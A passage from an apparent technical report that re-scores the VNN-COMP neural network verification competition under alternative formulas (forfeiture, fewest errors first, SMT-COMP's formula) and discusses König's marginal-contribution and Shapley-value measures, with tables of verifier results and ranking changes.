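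Winterer and colleagues explain the −2 by saying that any error makes a solver untrustworthy for that division. They also wanted to avoid discouraging new ideas. A solver that could solve every problem in a division still gains on average by entering if its chance of having a bug there is below one third. Under simple forfeiture, a faulty solver scores no lower than if it had not entered.

The next table applies these formulas to 2026, treating each benchmark as a division:

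| Verifier | Wrong answers | Published | Forfeiture | Fewest errors first | SMT-COMP's overall formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2344.0 (1) | 2260.9 (2) | 6 | 35.5 (2) |
| Vibecheck | 0 | 2278.6 (2) | 2278.6 (1) | 1 | 38.7 (1) |
| PyRAT | 0 | 1813.6 (3) | 1813.6 (3) | 2 | 28.6 (3) |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 1725.5 (4) | 1725.5 (4) | 12 | 17.4 (5) |
| NNV | 0 | 1149.5 (5) | 1149.5 (5) | 3 | 16.7 (6) |
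| CORA | 1 | 1055.5 (6) | 971.5 (8) | 7 | 12.0 (8) |
| Bright | 0 | 1000.5 (7) | 1000.5 (6) | 4 | 18.2 (4) |
| n2v | 0 | 984.5 (8) | 984.5 (7) | 5 | 13.0 (7) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 665.3 (9) | 665.3 (9) | 10 | 4.5 (9) |
| ACT | 10 | 650.3 (10) | 578.8 (10) | 9 | 1.1 (11) |
| nnenum | 58 | 489.3 (11) | 358.1 (12) | 11 | −12.5 (12) |
| SobolBox | 2 | 450.8 (12) | 450.8 (11) | 8 | 3.3 (10) |
| Agate | 955 | 0 (13) | 0 (13) | 13 | −65.9 (13) |

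Vibecheck also wins under SMT-COMP's overall formula, again only because of α,β-CROWN's single error. If α,β-CROWN had left that instance unanswered, it would have won by 40.8 to 38.7. In 2025 the formula would have kept α,β-CROWN first but put PyRAT ahead of NeuralSAT, 20.6 to 14.8, because NeuralSAT had errors on two benchmarks of 200 instances each.

### What a verifier adds to the others

All of these formulas judge a verifier by its own results, but a user who can run several verifiers may care more about what each one adds to the others. König (2025) criticises VNN-COMP's ranking on this ground in the thesis *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*. He argues that a total score hides verifiers with narrow but distinct strengths and suggests that one method beats all others.

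König uses two measures. A verifier's *marginal contribution* is the number of instances that only it can solve. Its *Shapley value* is the number of newly solved instances it contributes when the verifiers are added to a set one by one, averaged over every possible order.

Suppose verifiers A and B solve the same three instances and C solves one other instance. A and B each have a marginal contribution of 0, because removing either one loses no solved instances, and C's is 1. The Shapley value averages a verifier's contribution over all the orders in which the verifiers could be added. A adds three instances if it comes before B and none if it comes after, so A and B each get 1.5 and C gets 1.

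König tested eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 image-recognition networks. The results for five of them on 2,500 instances with handwritten digits show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Verifier | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 16 | 618 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 18 | 600 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 20 | 312 |
| Neurify | 871 | 26 | 265 |
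| BaBSB | 358 | 23 | 118 |

VeriNet solved the most instances but had the smallest marginal contribution, though the Shapley values give the same order as the plain count. König's tests of three GPU-based verifiers show the same pattern. On the digit networks, α,β-CROWN solved the most instances, 2,247, but had a marginal contribution of 0.

On networks that classify small colour photographs, König's results also differ from VNN-COMP's official order. BaDNB, the method behind oval, solved 2,332 of 2,500 instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 1,828. Their marginal contributions were 250 and 7. In VNN-COMP 2021, oval finished nearly 200 points behind α,β-CROWN. The two comparisons measure different things because VNN-COMP teams tune their verifiers to the benchmarks. König also reports that verifiers complemented each other in the 2022 competition. On fully connected networks, nnenum and PeregriNN,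 which officially placed fourth and sixth, each solved many instances that the other did not.

Marginal contribution would be a poor basis for VNN-COMP's main ranking. In 2026 at least two verifiers solved every instance on ten of the 24 benchmarks, so no verifier could have a marginal contribution on those 1,804 instances. Two similar verifiers can also reduce each other's marginal contribution. NNV and n2v come from the same team, and n2v reimplements NNV's methods in another programming language. An instance that only these two solve would count for neither.

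Unchecked proofs would matter even more under this measure than they do now. On vit_2023, up to 77 of ACT's 200 proofs may be on instances that no other verifier settled. ACT, which placed tenth, could therefore rank near the top for answers that nobody has confirmed. SMT-COMP gives a separate award for the largest contribution and excludes any solver with an error in the division.

### Which places change

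An arrow shows the published place and the new one.

| Formula | 2026 | 2025, zero tolerance | Earlier editions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved instances | Bright 7→5, NNV 5→6, CORA 6→7, ACT 10→9, SuperSimple 9→10 | nnenum 6→5, SobolBox 7→6, NNV 5→7 | 2024: nnenum 4→3, Marabou 3→4, NeVer2 6→5, CORA 7→6, NNV 5→7. 2022: PeregriNN 6→5, Marabou 7→6, CGDTest 5→7, VERAPAK 10→9, AveriNN 11→10, FastBATLLNN 9→11 |
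| One benchmark left out | NeuralSAT 4→3 and PyRAT 3→4 without safenlp_2024; other removals affect places 6 to 12 | nnenum 6→5 and NNV 5→6 without cifar100 or dist_shift | 2021: oval 4→3 and ERAN 3→4 without cifar10_resnet |
| Double weight for proofs | ACT 10→9, SuperSimple 9→10 | None | |
| Forfeiture | Vibecheck 2→1, α,β-CROWN 1→2, Bright 7→6, n2v 8→7, CORA 6→8, SobolBox 12→11, nnenum 11→12 | None | 2024: NNV 5→4, nnenum 4→5. 2022: PeregriNN 6→5. 2021: Debona loses sixth place |
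| Fewest errors first | Vibecheck 2→1, α,β-CROWN 1→6, NeuralSAT 4→12, and all others except nnenum and Agate | PyRAT 3→2, NNV 5→3, nnenum 6→4, CORA 4→5, NeuralSAT 2→6 | 2024: NNV 5→3, Marabou 3→8. 2022: MN-BaB 2→1, α,β-CROWN 1→8. 2021: nnenum 8→5, Marabou 5→12 (main changes only) |
| SMT-COMP's overall formula | Vibecheck 2→1, α,β-CROWN 1→2, Bright 7→4, NeuralSAT 4→5, NNV 5→6, n2v 8→7, CORA 6→8, SobolBox 12→10, ACT 10→11, nnenum 11→12 | PyRAT 3→2, NeuralSAT 2→3, nnenum 6→4, CORA 4→6 | |
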